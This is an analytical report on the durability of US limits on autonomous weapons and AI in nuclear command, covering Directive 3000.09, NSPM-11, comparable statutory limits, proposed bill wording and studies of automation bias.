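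### The Directive from 2012 to 2023

When Trump first took office in January 2017, the Directive was four years old, and the new defense secretary could have canceled it with a signature. The first Trump administration kept it and defended its flexible standard abroad in the 2018 white paper. However, the administration gave up little by keeping the Directive, because the standard restricted the Pentagon little.

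An internal deadline prompted the 2023 reissue. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the revision, told reporters that the department "is obligated every 10 years to reissue, update or cancel directives," according to Breaking Defense. The Biden administration could have let the policy lapse but chose to renew it.

Accounts differ on how much the renewal changed the policy. An official quoted in the Department of Defense's report called it "a clarification, not a major change." Human Rights Watch, which wanted a much stricter policy, agreed that the new text did not radically change the old one. But the think tank CNAS called it the first major policy update since 2012 when introducing an analysis in *NOTEWORTHY* by Paul Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original.

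The new version of the Directive kept the standard of human judgment but changed the procedure for applying it. It set up a senior-level oversight group and clarified what each office had to do, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Under the old version, one person told the outlet, it "wasn't necessarily clear what to do" to start a review or whom to ask. If that is right, the Directive's strongest check lacked a clear procedure for its first decade. A rule that few people know how to use is unlikely to provoke enough opposition to be repealed, so the Directive's survival through those ten years is weaker evidence of durability than it seems.

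### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and requires a review every year after that, because AI is changing so quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, similarly told NOTUS that a new policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

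Yearly reviews would help the Pentagon keep up, but they would also make the Directive less stable. Under the ten-year cycle, officials who wanted looser rules had to persuade the department to reopen a settled policy. They could instead ask for changes at every annual review, and defenders of the existing rules would have to win the argument each time.

NSPM-11 doesn't settle whether the new rules should be looser. The updated Directive must be consistent with a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but the Pentagon will decide which barriers are unnecessary. The senior review, with its two rounds of approval, is an obvious candidate for removal, though the memorandum doesn't mention it.

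Other passages could support keeping the safeguards. Trump promises to speed up AI purchases while "maintaining rigorous oversight," and criticizes competitors for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight." The memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." A strict reading would require more than the 2023 Directive does, because the Directive lets some weapons operate without supervision. On a looser reading, the Pentagon could comply by retraining a weapon's software after it hits the wrong target.

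The passage on the Directive calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." The memorandum defines a chain of command as a succession of individuals, which implies that people hold the authority to use force. But a commander who orders a drone to find and attack its own targets is using that authority. Trump signed the memorandum three months after the break with Anthropic, so the phrase may be meant to stop companies from interfering with military operations. A weapon that carried out its commander's orders regardless of its manufacturer's wishes would respect the chain of command even if nobody approved its targets.

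The published memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "human judgment," the Directive's central standard. Trump didn't tell the Pentagon whether to keep or drop the standard, and commentators differ on what will happen. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, calls the memorandum a "sweeping revision" of Biden-era guardrails. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says more cautiously that it "could" lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

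Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update than some critics were, but that Congress "could make a difference" by passing legislation that establishes "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. This is a significant concession, because he has argued that existing law already keeps humans involved in those decisions.

NSPM-11 also shows how quickly a president can remove an executive policy. One sentence in it rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. President Biden signed that memorandum in October 2024 to set rules for AI across the military and intelligence agencies, and it lasted less than twenty months. Trump needed no vote to cancel it and gave only the general reason that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy." He could have canceled the Directive the same way but asked for an update instead.

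### The overdue revision

Trump allowed 90 days for revising the Directive, which made the new version due on September 3, 2026. The Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Washington Post. No revised text was public as of December 6, 94 days after the deadline.

The 2023 version therefore appears to remain in force. The Pentagon could have signed a new version without publishing it, since the law requires it to notify congressional committees of a change but not the public. But the department published both earlier versions, so it is more likely that the revision has been delayed. Nobody outside the government can yet say what the revision will change.

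A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. Gallego (2026) focused mainly on the interests of US forces. If a poorly tested weapon killed American troops or civilians in a country that hosts them, that country might restrict American bases or flights. On this argument, weaker testing could let an adversary push American forces out of a region without fighting them, by manipulating a weapon to cause such an accident.

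Gallego asked Hegseth six sets of questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether it told allies when it fielded autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the department's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by June 26, but a letter from one senator has no legal force. The week after he sent the letter, and before the deadline, NOTUS reported that he had not heard back.

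The administration's position at the United Nations suggests what it might want. At talks in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats forced the removal of several safeguards from a proposed framework on autonomous weapons, IANS reported. One would have required humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack, and another would have required the weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable". The revised document also dropped references to traceability, the ability to work out afterwards how a system reached a decision. The 2023 Directive has related requirements, including realistic testing and technology that staff can audit.

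This evidence is suggestive at most, because a government can oppose an international rule while keeping a similar one at home, and the revised UN document still calls for human control and judgment. But it shows that the administration objects to some safeguards even when they are not legally binding.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a command that will want to field these weapons quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo from the officials setting it up. They were due to send implementation guidance to the armed forces by December 4, with no revised Directive yet public. They plan to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7 and have the command in initial operation by October 1, 2027. If Congress doesn't pass legislation for the command, they wrote, the defense secretary "can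 delegate available authorities as necessary."

If the Pentagon keeps to this schedule, a four-star headquarters responsible for rapidly building uncrewed forces will soon take part in debates over the Directive. Its leaders might value strict testing, since their own troops would depend on the weapons. But they would also have a strong interest in faster approvals, which they could argue for at each yearly review.

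The Directive's record is good evidence that its broad standard can last. Administrations of both parties have accepted "appropriate levels of human judgment," perhaps because the phrase leaves them so much freedom. There is much less evidence that the senior review and the other procedures that limit this freedom can last. The Pentagon could remove or loosen them without changing the phrase, and supporters and critics would then disagree about whether the policy had survived.

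### The nuclear pledge in Trump's second term

The nuclear pledge appeared in a posture review, and the second Trump administration has not produced a posture review. The Pentagon has instead carried out a smaller Nuclear Strategy Review, which is guiding changes to its instructions for using nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the new instructions will put more emphasis on tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, and on options for limited nuclear strikes. Officials previewed the changes at a conference in Omaha in August 2026.

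The 2022 posture review is therefore still the most recent one, and its pledge remains in place partly because nobody has replaced the document. This gives the pledge weaker standing than the Directive, which was renewed in 2023. A new posture review would have made the administration either repeat the pledge or publicly omit it. Presidents normally keep detailed guidance on nuclear use secret, so the public might not learn of a change to that guidance.

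The move toward limited strikes could also make the pledge more important. A president with more options needs advisers to prepare and compare them, possibly during a fast-changing regional war. Software could speed up that work, which the pledge covers because it promises to keep a human involved in *informing* the president. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that China and Russia are also pursuing "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars. All this would give planners more reason to rely on AI when they prepare a nuclear strike, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to let AI choose one.

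In the United States' report to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop. This is the strongest evidence that the pledge has survived. The administration has discarded much of Biden's AI policy and could easily have dropped this promise too. But governments write these reports partly to reassure other countries, and repeating a promise in them is easy.

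The wording also differs slightly. In 2022, the government promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 version, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's guide to the pledge, omits the phrase "all actions critical to."

The omission could make the promise either broader or narrower. The word "critical" limited the old version to the most important actions, so removing it might extend human involvement to minor ones. But "all actions" implied that each important step needed a human, and without those words officials could say that one person somewhere in the process was enough. For example, software might judge that an attack was real and draw up the president's options, while an officer read only the final summary. The 2022 wording gives a critic a good argument that a human should also have checked the warning,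 but that argument is weaker under the 2026 wording.

The drafters may simply have shortened a long sentence. There is no sign that they meant to change the policy, and the administration has not announced a change. But an executive policy with several versions can become less clear without anyone deciding to weaken it.

Something similar happened in June 2026, weeks after the treaty conference, when Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. Biden's administration had issued the memorandum with a framework that listed uses of AI forbidden to national security agencies, and the rescinded guidance almost certainly included this framework. One forbidden use was removing a human from the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. The framework gave agencies a direct instruction, whereas the posture review had only described US policy.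 The published text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

The nuclear rule seems to have disappeared because it was part of a larger policy that Trump disliked. The administration probably wasn't trying to remove the rule itself, since it had just repeated the pledge to other governments. Section 1638 is weaker than that rule, but it is a statute, so Trump's memorandum left it in force.

The idea behind the nuclear pledge therefore looks secure for now, because an administration hostile to Biden's AI policies still endorses it and military leaders agree with it. The written policy is weaker than it was in 2024, consisting of a sentence in a previous president's review and a shorter version in a diplomatic report. The pledge has lasted mainly because officials agree with it, and these documents would do little to preserve it if officials changed their minds.

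### Why survival so far is weak evidence

A short record can't rule out a substantial risk. Suppose there were a one in ten chance each year of an administration abandoning the nuclear pledge. The pledge would still have had about a 66 percent chance of lasting the four years since October 2022, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high. Yet at the same rate, the chance of an administration abandoning it during a single presidential term would be about one in three.

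The Directive has lasted longer. With the same yearly risk, it would have had only about a 23 percent chance of lasting fourteen years, so the real risk has probably been lower. But this calculation assumes a constant risk, and the risk probably rises sharply when a president badly wants to do something the policy discourages. Past calm years are little evidence of how a president would behave then.

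Neither policy has been tested in a nuclear crisis, so the pledge's survival since 2022 doesn't show that officials would keep to it in one. If a president had six minutes to respond to a warning, and officials believed software could assess it faster than people, they might bypass a human check without formally changing any policy. They could tell themselves that the president's final approval still kept a human in the loop.

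The war with Iran shows that the Directive can remain in force while the decisions it was meant to protect move to software it doesn't cover. The US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Washington Post reporting cited by IANS. That is about one target every minute and a half, although many officers would have shared the work. The Pentagon didn't have to amend the Directive to do this, because the Directive governs weapons and the chatbot was helping people choose what to attack.

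Programs can also depart from a policy that is still in force, so a policy's age is a poor measure of its effect. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Officials said that some weapons and other projects don't always follow those guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The guidelines are separate from the Directive, so the finding isn't evidence that anyone has skipped the senior review.

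More capable weapons will create further problems of interpretation. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. The operators have chosen a specific group of targets, so the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that a person chose. The question would not come up with a simpler drone, which would have missed or returned to base.

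For most of the Directive's history, machines were bad at choosing targets, so the military lost little by keeping people involved. As software improves, a commander will lose more time, and perhaps more accuracy, by waiting for a person. The same could become true of judging a nuclear warning. The policies have lasted through the years when they were easiest to keep, and a president who later found them too restrictive could still change either one without asking Congress.

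## What happened to other limits on force once they became law

Presidents' ability to loosen other limits on force they inherited has depended partly on whether Congress or the executive wrote them. Congress passed laws restricting interrogation methods and research on small nuclear weapons, and it ordered the Pentagon to run a center for protecting civilians. It left decisions about using anti-personnel landmines mostly to the executive. In each case a later administration wanted more freedom than the rule allowed, and the outcomes were very different.

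### An interrogation limit that has held

On January 22, 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama signed Executive Order 13491, which limited American interrogators to the methods in an Army field manual. A 2005 law already held the military to the manual, but not the CIA, which had waterboarded prisoners after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Any later president could have withdrawn Obama's order.

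In June 2015, Senator Patrick Leahy told colleagues that Congress had "unfinished business" on the subject, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015). The advocacy group Human Rights First quoted David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, who supported applying the manual to the whole government. The group described the proposed amendment as a way to prevent any future administration from authorizing torture. The sponsors of the 2023 nuclear launch bill had a similar aim.

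Congress enacted the limit on November 25, 2015, as section 1045 of the defense act for fiscal year 2016. Obama had vetoed an earlier version of that act for other reasons, so this rule also depended on whether a much larger bill became law. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, explained that section 1045 extended the 2005 restriction from the military to all agents of the US government.

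Congress limited interrogators to a published list of permitted methods and banned all others. Torture was already a federal crime when the CIA ran its interrogation program, but Justice Department lawyers had defined it so narrowly that they could approve waterboarding. Lawyers have much less room to dispute whether a manual lists a method than what a general word like "torture" means.

Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding and worse. In January 2017, newspapers published a draft executive order that would have revoked Obama's order and started a review of whether to revive the CIA program. Trump never signed it. He said he still thought torture worked but would defer to his defense secretary, James Mattis, who opposed it. Section 1045 is still in the U.S. Code.

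This can't be credited to the statute alone, because Mattis might have prevailed without it and Obama's order also stayed in place. But Trump would have accomplished little by withdrawing the order alone, because the statute imposed the same limit. He would also have needed Congress to repeal a provision it had passed little more than a year earlier, or lawyers willing to find a way around it.

The law left at least one possible way around the limit. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–92* (2015) refers to the manual in force when the act passed or "any similar successor Army Field Manual." The Pentagon can therefore rewrite the list, although the word "similar" limits how much it can change. A writer for Lawfare considered whether the Trump administration might put harsher methods in a classified annex, but a colleague pointed out that section 1045 requires the manual to remain public. The writer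 also thought much would depend on who ran the government's main legal offices and whether the public learned how those offices interpreted the law.

The gap remained open under President Biden. Marine Corps Times' *Army interrogation manual needs revisions to prevent torture, advocates warn* reports that advocates asked Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to add an explicit ban on the CIA's best-known techniques. They worried that a future administration would look for loopholes, though they didn't claim that anyone was using those techniques at the time.

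### A research ban that Congress repealed

In 1993, Congress barred research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The ban took the name of its sponsors, Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse. Its supporters feared that small nuclear weapons would seem more usable than large ones.

The George W. Bush administration wanted to study such weapons, partly for destroying buried targets. Kucia's *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research* reports that it asked Congress to repeal the ban on March 4, 2003. The Pentagon complained that the law had "negatively affected" its efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction. This complaint is good evidence that officials were obeying the ban, because it would not have hindered them if they had ignored it.

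The Spratt-Furse law also shows the drawback of writing a ban broadly. It prohibited even early studies, so the administration could argue for repeal by saying it wanted only to do research and had no plans to build anything. The request was for little money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives* notes that the ban itself involved no funding, but opponents saw a step toward new weapons. They also argued that repeal would make it harder to persuade other countries not to develop their own.

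Republicans controlled both chambers, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the repeal. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy tried to keep the ban when the bill reached the floor in May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons*. CBS News' *Congress Moves To Lift Nuke Ban* describes two compromises. Senator Jack Reed, who would help write one of the 2026 bills on autonomous weapons, proposed allowing research but keeping the ban on development. John Warner, the committee's Republican chairman, proposed repealing the whole ban but requiring Congress's approval before the government could develop a weapon.

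The final law was close to Warner's proposal. It repealed the 1993 ban but prohibited the energy secretary, whose department designs nuclear warheads, from starting engineering development of a low-yield weapon "unless specifically authorized by Congress." It also required three departments to report on whether the repeal would hurt efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Record, Spratt told the House that the administration had "basically won that argument" and that members had changed the law to address the problem.

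Bush signed the repeal on November 24, 2003, as the Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research* reports. The ban had lasted almost exactly ten years. The administration needed more than eight months to end it, even though its own party controlled Congress, and had to explain publicly why it wanted the change. Opponents failed to stop the repeal, but they kept a requirement that Congress approve any actual weapon.

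### A center that lost most of its staff

In December 2022, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, Congress required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Under title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defense secretary "shall operate" the center. Its nine purposes include building a repository of information on civilian harm and drawing lessons from past incidents. The secretary must also publish an annual report on the center's work. The statute doesn't set a minimum budget or staff size.

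The center was part of a larger program that the Pentagon had designed itself. In early 2025, Secretary Hegseth asked senior commanders about cutting that program, and none wanted to eliminate it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine preferred the mildest option he offered, a 65 percent cut in staff. Two others, including the commander who oversees the nuclear arsenal, rejected all his options and asked to keep the whole program. Central Command warned that cuts would make its forces more likely to misidentify targets.

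On May 29, 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center. Congress had not repealed it a year later, but by then the program had largely stopped working. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Army had stopped funding a database of civilian harm, that the program's steering committee had not met since December 2024, and that many of its staff had left or moved to other jobs. The database would have helped the center with three of its nine statutory purposes.

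Hegseth hadn't announced a decision on the proposed cuts as of April 2026, but some parts of the military had stopped investing in the program because they expected it to change. One official told the inspector general that the command didn't want to spend money on something that might soon look very different. The result was much the same as if Hegseth had ordered the cuts, but critics had no formal order to oppose.

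The center, which Congress had specifically required, went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, a cut of 78 percent, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Defense One reports that the program as a whole fell from a little under 200 people to around two dozen, a cut of almost 90 percent. The statute may have saved a few jobs at the center, but the difference between the two cuts is small and the counts come from different sources.

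Under Secretary Elbridge Colby told the inspector general that the Pentagon was obeying the law because the center "continues to operate with dedicated full-time staff." The inspector general disagreed because the statute gives the center specific tasks and Colby hadn't explained how it would carry them out. Colby can reasonably argue that nine people can operate a center, but his argument is much weaker for the repository, which the law names as one of the center's purposes and which the Pentagon had stopped building.

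Fewer staff don't necessarily mean proportionately less work. The center reported that an AI assistant it helped develop cut the time needed to assess an operation's civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an Army exercise, but that figure doesn't show whether the assessments were as good. Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm before the department forced him out, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had kept "a thread of the program" mainly so it could say it was following the law.

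Members of Congress could at least point to a statute. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The inspector general could also check the center against duties that Hegseth couldn't rewrite, one of the benefits supporters of codification expect. But neither the members nor the inspector general could make the Pentagon hire anyone.

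In April 2026, after American strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in Yemen and Iran, Colby proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff. Defense One attributes the proposal to pressure from Congress and commanders. It isn't clear whether Hegseth approved the plan, but if he did, he could restaff the center without a new law. A less encouraging sign for the program's supporters came in September, when the United States sent no delegation to a NATO meeting of a civilian protection group it had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

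### Landmine policy without a statute

American policy on using anti-personnel landmines has changed direction three times since 2020. Obama had barred their use outside the Korean Peninsula. In January 2020, Trump canceled that policy because, the White House said, it could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage." The new policy let commanders use mines anywhere if the mines could destroy or deactivate themselves, as the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* explains.

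*Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022) reports that President Biden restored the Korea-only rule on June 21, 2022. According to the Stimson Center, his administration agreed two years later to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine and approved a second shipment twelve days after the first. An administration can therefore depart from an executive policy that it wrote itself.

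Trump then rescinded Biden's policy. A Department of War (2025) memo, signed by Hegseth on December 2, 2025, removed the geographic limits and let regional and other senior commanders approve the use of mines. It called for a new permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published that policy, so the interim rules are probably still in force. The Directive's revision is also well past a 90-day deadline.

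Hegseth's memo still forbids the US military to use persistent anti-personnel mines, which can stay dangerous for decades. Any mine the military uses must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to deactivate if that fails. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, says the United States now has no ban on using anti-personnel mines, but that is true only of the self-destructing kind. Trump's 2020 policy also ruled out persistent mines. Both parties accept that ban, and it has lasted without a statute. They disagree about self-destructing mines, and the policy on those has changed with each change of party in the White House since 2017. Biden took 17 months to reverse Trump's policy, and Trump took more than ten months to reverse Biden's.

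### How each kind of limit fails

An administration that wants to escape a limit will usually try the easiest way, which depends on the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | Easiest way out | Who has to agree | What the public is likely to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory ban on a specific act | Repeal, or a narrow reading of the text | Congress for repeal, government lawyers for a new reading | A public vote on repeal, but possibly nothing if the legal opinion is secret |
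| Statutory duty to run an office or process | Keep the office but cut its staff and money | Mainly the defense secretary | Little, unless inspectors, required reports or former staff reveal it |
| Executive policy | Replace it or make an exception | The president or defense secretary | A new policy, if the administration publishes it |

A ban on a specific act needs little money or staff, so an administration can't weaken it much through the budget. A duty to run an office can remain law for years while the office does less and less. For example, cutting the civilian protection staff didn't require the vote that repealing the law would have. When Congress leaves a rule to the executive, the rule lasts only as long as presidents agree with it.

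These four cases show ways that a limit can survive or fail, but not how often each happens. Estimating that would require a larger set that included laws no president ever wanted to break and violations that never became public. The interrogation limit might have survived without a statute, and a different Congress might have kept the research ban.

### Which cases the new proposals resemble

The proposed ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons most resembles the interrogation limit. It would forbid a particular act, need no new office, and have the support of senior military figures. If a future president wanted automated retaliation, signing a new policy would no longer be enough. The president could ask Congress for repeal, as Bush did in 2003, but that took more than eight months, and a president could hardly ask during a nuclear crisis.

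However, the launch ban would be easier to reinterpret than the interrogation limit. An interrogator can look up permitted methods in a public manual. Nobody has published a comparable list of what software may do before it, rather than the president, is making the decision, and much of the nuclear command system is secret. The Spratt-Furse research ban shows the risk of making the rule too broad in response. If the launch ban also covered software for checking warnings, the military could bring Congress a practical complaint much like the one that helped end the research ban.

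The Directive's senior review is more like the civilian protection center. The officials who approve autonomous weapons need staff to examine designs, and they depend on a testing office that already faces a deep budget cut. One required approval comes from the under secretary for policy, Colby, who has already argued that the Pentagon satisfies one statutory duty because the center still has full-time staff.

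Unlike the center, which has no power to stop a strike, the senior review can stop a weapon. If Congress made the review's approval a legal condition for fielding a weapon, cutting the reviewers' staff would delay weapons the Pentagon wants. The Pentagon would then have a reason to pay for the reviews, or to approve weapons after barely looking at them. A law that required only the officials' signatures would make such cursory approval easy.

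## What the proposed wording would forbid, and who could enforce it

Four cases show how much the competing texts would restrict. In the first, a machine launches a nuclear weapon with no human decision. In the second, software filters the warning of an attack and ranks the responses, and the president approves one within minutes. The other two involve conventional weapons. In one, a drone picks its own target inside an area a commander has set, and in the other, a ship's defenses fire automatically at incoming missiles.

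| Text | Launch with no human decision | Software ranks options, president approves quickly | Drone picks its own target | Ship fires automatically at missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledge | Breaks it | Breaks it if nobody checks the software's work | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638 | Against stated policy | Allowed | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2023 launch bill | Forbidden, unless people chose the targets in advance | Probably allowed | Not covered | Not covered |
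| 2023 Directive | Needs senior review, which it should fail | Probably not covered | Allowed after senior review | Allowed without senior review if supervised |
| Senate committee text | Forbidden, but arguable if the president ordered it in advance | Depends on the word "for" | Allowed after a smaller review | Allowed without review if supervised |

### A launch with no human decision

If sensors reported incoming missiles and a computer fired back without human approval, that would break the nuclear pledge under any interpretation, but breaking the pledge has no legal consequence.

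The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* does not neatly fit a launch by a machine acting alone. Its principle of positive human action applies to the "execution of decisions by the President," and in such a launch there would be no presidential decision to execute. The words apply better to retaliation that a president orders in advance and a machine later carries out. A launch with no decision at all would still compromise nuclear safeguards in the ordinary sense, but Congress declared only that AI "should not" do so.

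The 2023 launch bill has a larger gap. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) defined meaningful human control as control over the choice and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. A machine that chose the moment of launch would fail that test. But the test applied only to an "autonomous weapons system," which the bill, following the Directive, defined as one that can select and engage targets. If officers had loaded a fixed target list years earlier and the computer decided only when to fire, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the ban didn't apply because people had selected the targets. The system McGiffin and Lowther proposed would have chosen among approved responses, so the bill would have covered it more clearly than a simpler dead hand.

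The U.S. Senate committee text avoids this problem because it forbids the defense secretary from using either AI or "autonomy" for the decision. The U.S. Senate bill by Coons and Reed, the committee's main source, defines autonomy to include any capability that makes an action automatic, so a crude electronic trigger would count. The committee also added the word "detonation," which Coons and Reed had left out. This helps cover bombs dropped from aircraft, which people don't ordinarily describe as launched.

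Under the phrase "decision to initiate," a president who had ordered automatic retaliation in advance could still argue that the decision was already made and the machine was only carrying it out. Lawyers need some version of this reading anyway to allow the automatic fuzes in nuclear warheads, which Congress surely doesn't mean to ban. The best reply is that a fuze works after someone has ordered a particular strike, while an automatic retaliation system (a "dead hand") determines whether there will be a strike at all. Congress could settle the matter by requiring a human decision at the time of each launch.

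The committee's ban also binds only the secretary. It presumably covers the forces under the secretary's authority, but it might not stop White House staff from consulting an AI model about whether to launch.

The 2023 bill and the committee text restrict use but not construction, so the Pentagon could design and build an automatic launch system and might not break the law until the system was in use. By contrast, the 1993 ban on small nuclear weapons stopped officials from doing even early research.

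### Options ranked by software

The quick-approval case is more realistic and much harder. The software combines satellite and radar readings, discards what it classifies as noise, and infers that an attack is under way. It then ranks five responses, and the president picks the first.

The president's approval alone can't satisfy the nuclear pledge, because the pledge also covers *informing* the president. But the pledge doesn't specify whether the person involved at that stage must check the software's conclusion or may pass it on unchecked.

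Section 1638 allows all of this and encourages some of it. It states Congress's view that AI could strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient, if officials took "particular care" over the risks.

The 2023 bill would have barred the use of an autonomous weapons system to "select or engage targets" for a nuclear launch, but its definition of such a system requires it to do both. Software that ranks targets can't attack them, so the bill would have covered it only if lawyers treated the sensors, software and missiles as one weapon system. The Directive has the same limit, although the "or" makes the bill appear stricter by suggesting that choosing targets is enough.

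The committee text would bar the secretary from using AI "for the decision" to launch. If "for" means *to make* the decision, the software would be legal because the president decides. If it means *in connection with* the decision, the ban would cover the ranking and perhaps the warning too. The first, narrower reading is more likely, since section 1638 already supports the use of AI in early warning and the committee didn't propose to repeal it. However, that reading would leave the second case almost unrestricted.

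The committee's review process might still cover the software, because it applies to AI capabilities as well as weapons. But the committee also copied a list of exceptions from the Directive, including "systems that are not weapon systems." That exclusion makes sense in the Directive, but here it could exempt much of the other software the law is meant to cover.

Other bills address such software more directly. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) covers AI that helps "prioritize" or "recommend" targets or courses of action, but only within an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The House defense bill would require guidelines that also cover such software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

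### Whether a quick approval is real control

People often accept bad advice from a machine even when they are free to reject it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT recommendations they could consult or ignore. All had completed 20 hours of AI training. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

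*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), an earlier study, is closer to a decision about force. Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed themselves, and their performance got substantially worse.

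Neither experiment reproduces a nuclear alert. The medical trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it measures the effect of bad advice but can't show whether doctors would do better alone. The doctors given bad advice still got most of the diagnoses right, so human review had some value. But they had more than twelve minutes per case on average and could consult other sources, while a president might have six minutes and only the software's summary.

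Training may not solve the problem. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report an experiment in which 9,000 people in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to over-rely on it than those with none, and the tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

A person checking a nuclear warning needs evidence that doesn't come from the system that issued it. In the best-known case of someone overruling such a warning, in 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the report. The United States also looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites and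 ground radars. If one program filtered the data from both before anyone saw it, a single error could make them seem to agree.

Conventional targeting has already moved toward quick approvals. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite a New Yorker report that a person using the Pentagon's Maven software needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. Zaza Tsotniashvili told them that Congress needed to add more specific rules to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial."

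Approval in the second case is therefore real control only if someone can compare the warning with evidence the software hasn't processed, has time to do so, and can refuse the recommendation. None of the five texts requires these things. Representative Beyer's July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), comes closest with its five-year duty to check targets against a source other than AI. That duty would not fully solve the nuclear problem, because an officer could correctly verify that a target was a Russian missile silo even if the warning of a Russian attack was false.

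### A drone that picks its own target

A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then usually destroys itself in the attack. Just Security describes one example, the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, even when its radio link is jammed.

The Directive would let an American commander use a similar weapon once it had passed the senior review. The commander's judgment would consist of choosing where and when to send it, estimating what it might find there and setting how long it could search. The Pentagon could avoid the review by calling the weapon semi-autonomous, if an operator had chosen a "specific target group" for it. The Directive doesn't specify how closely the operator must define the group.

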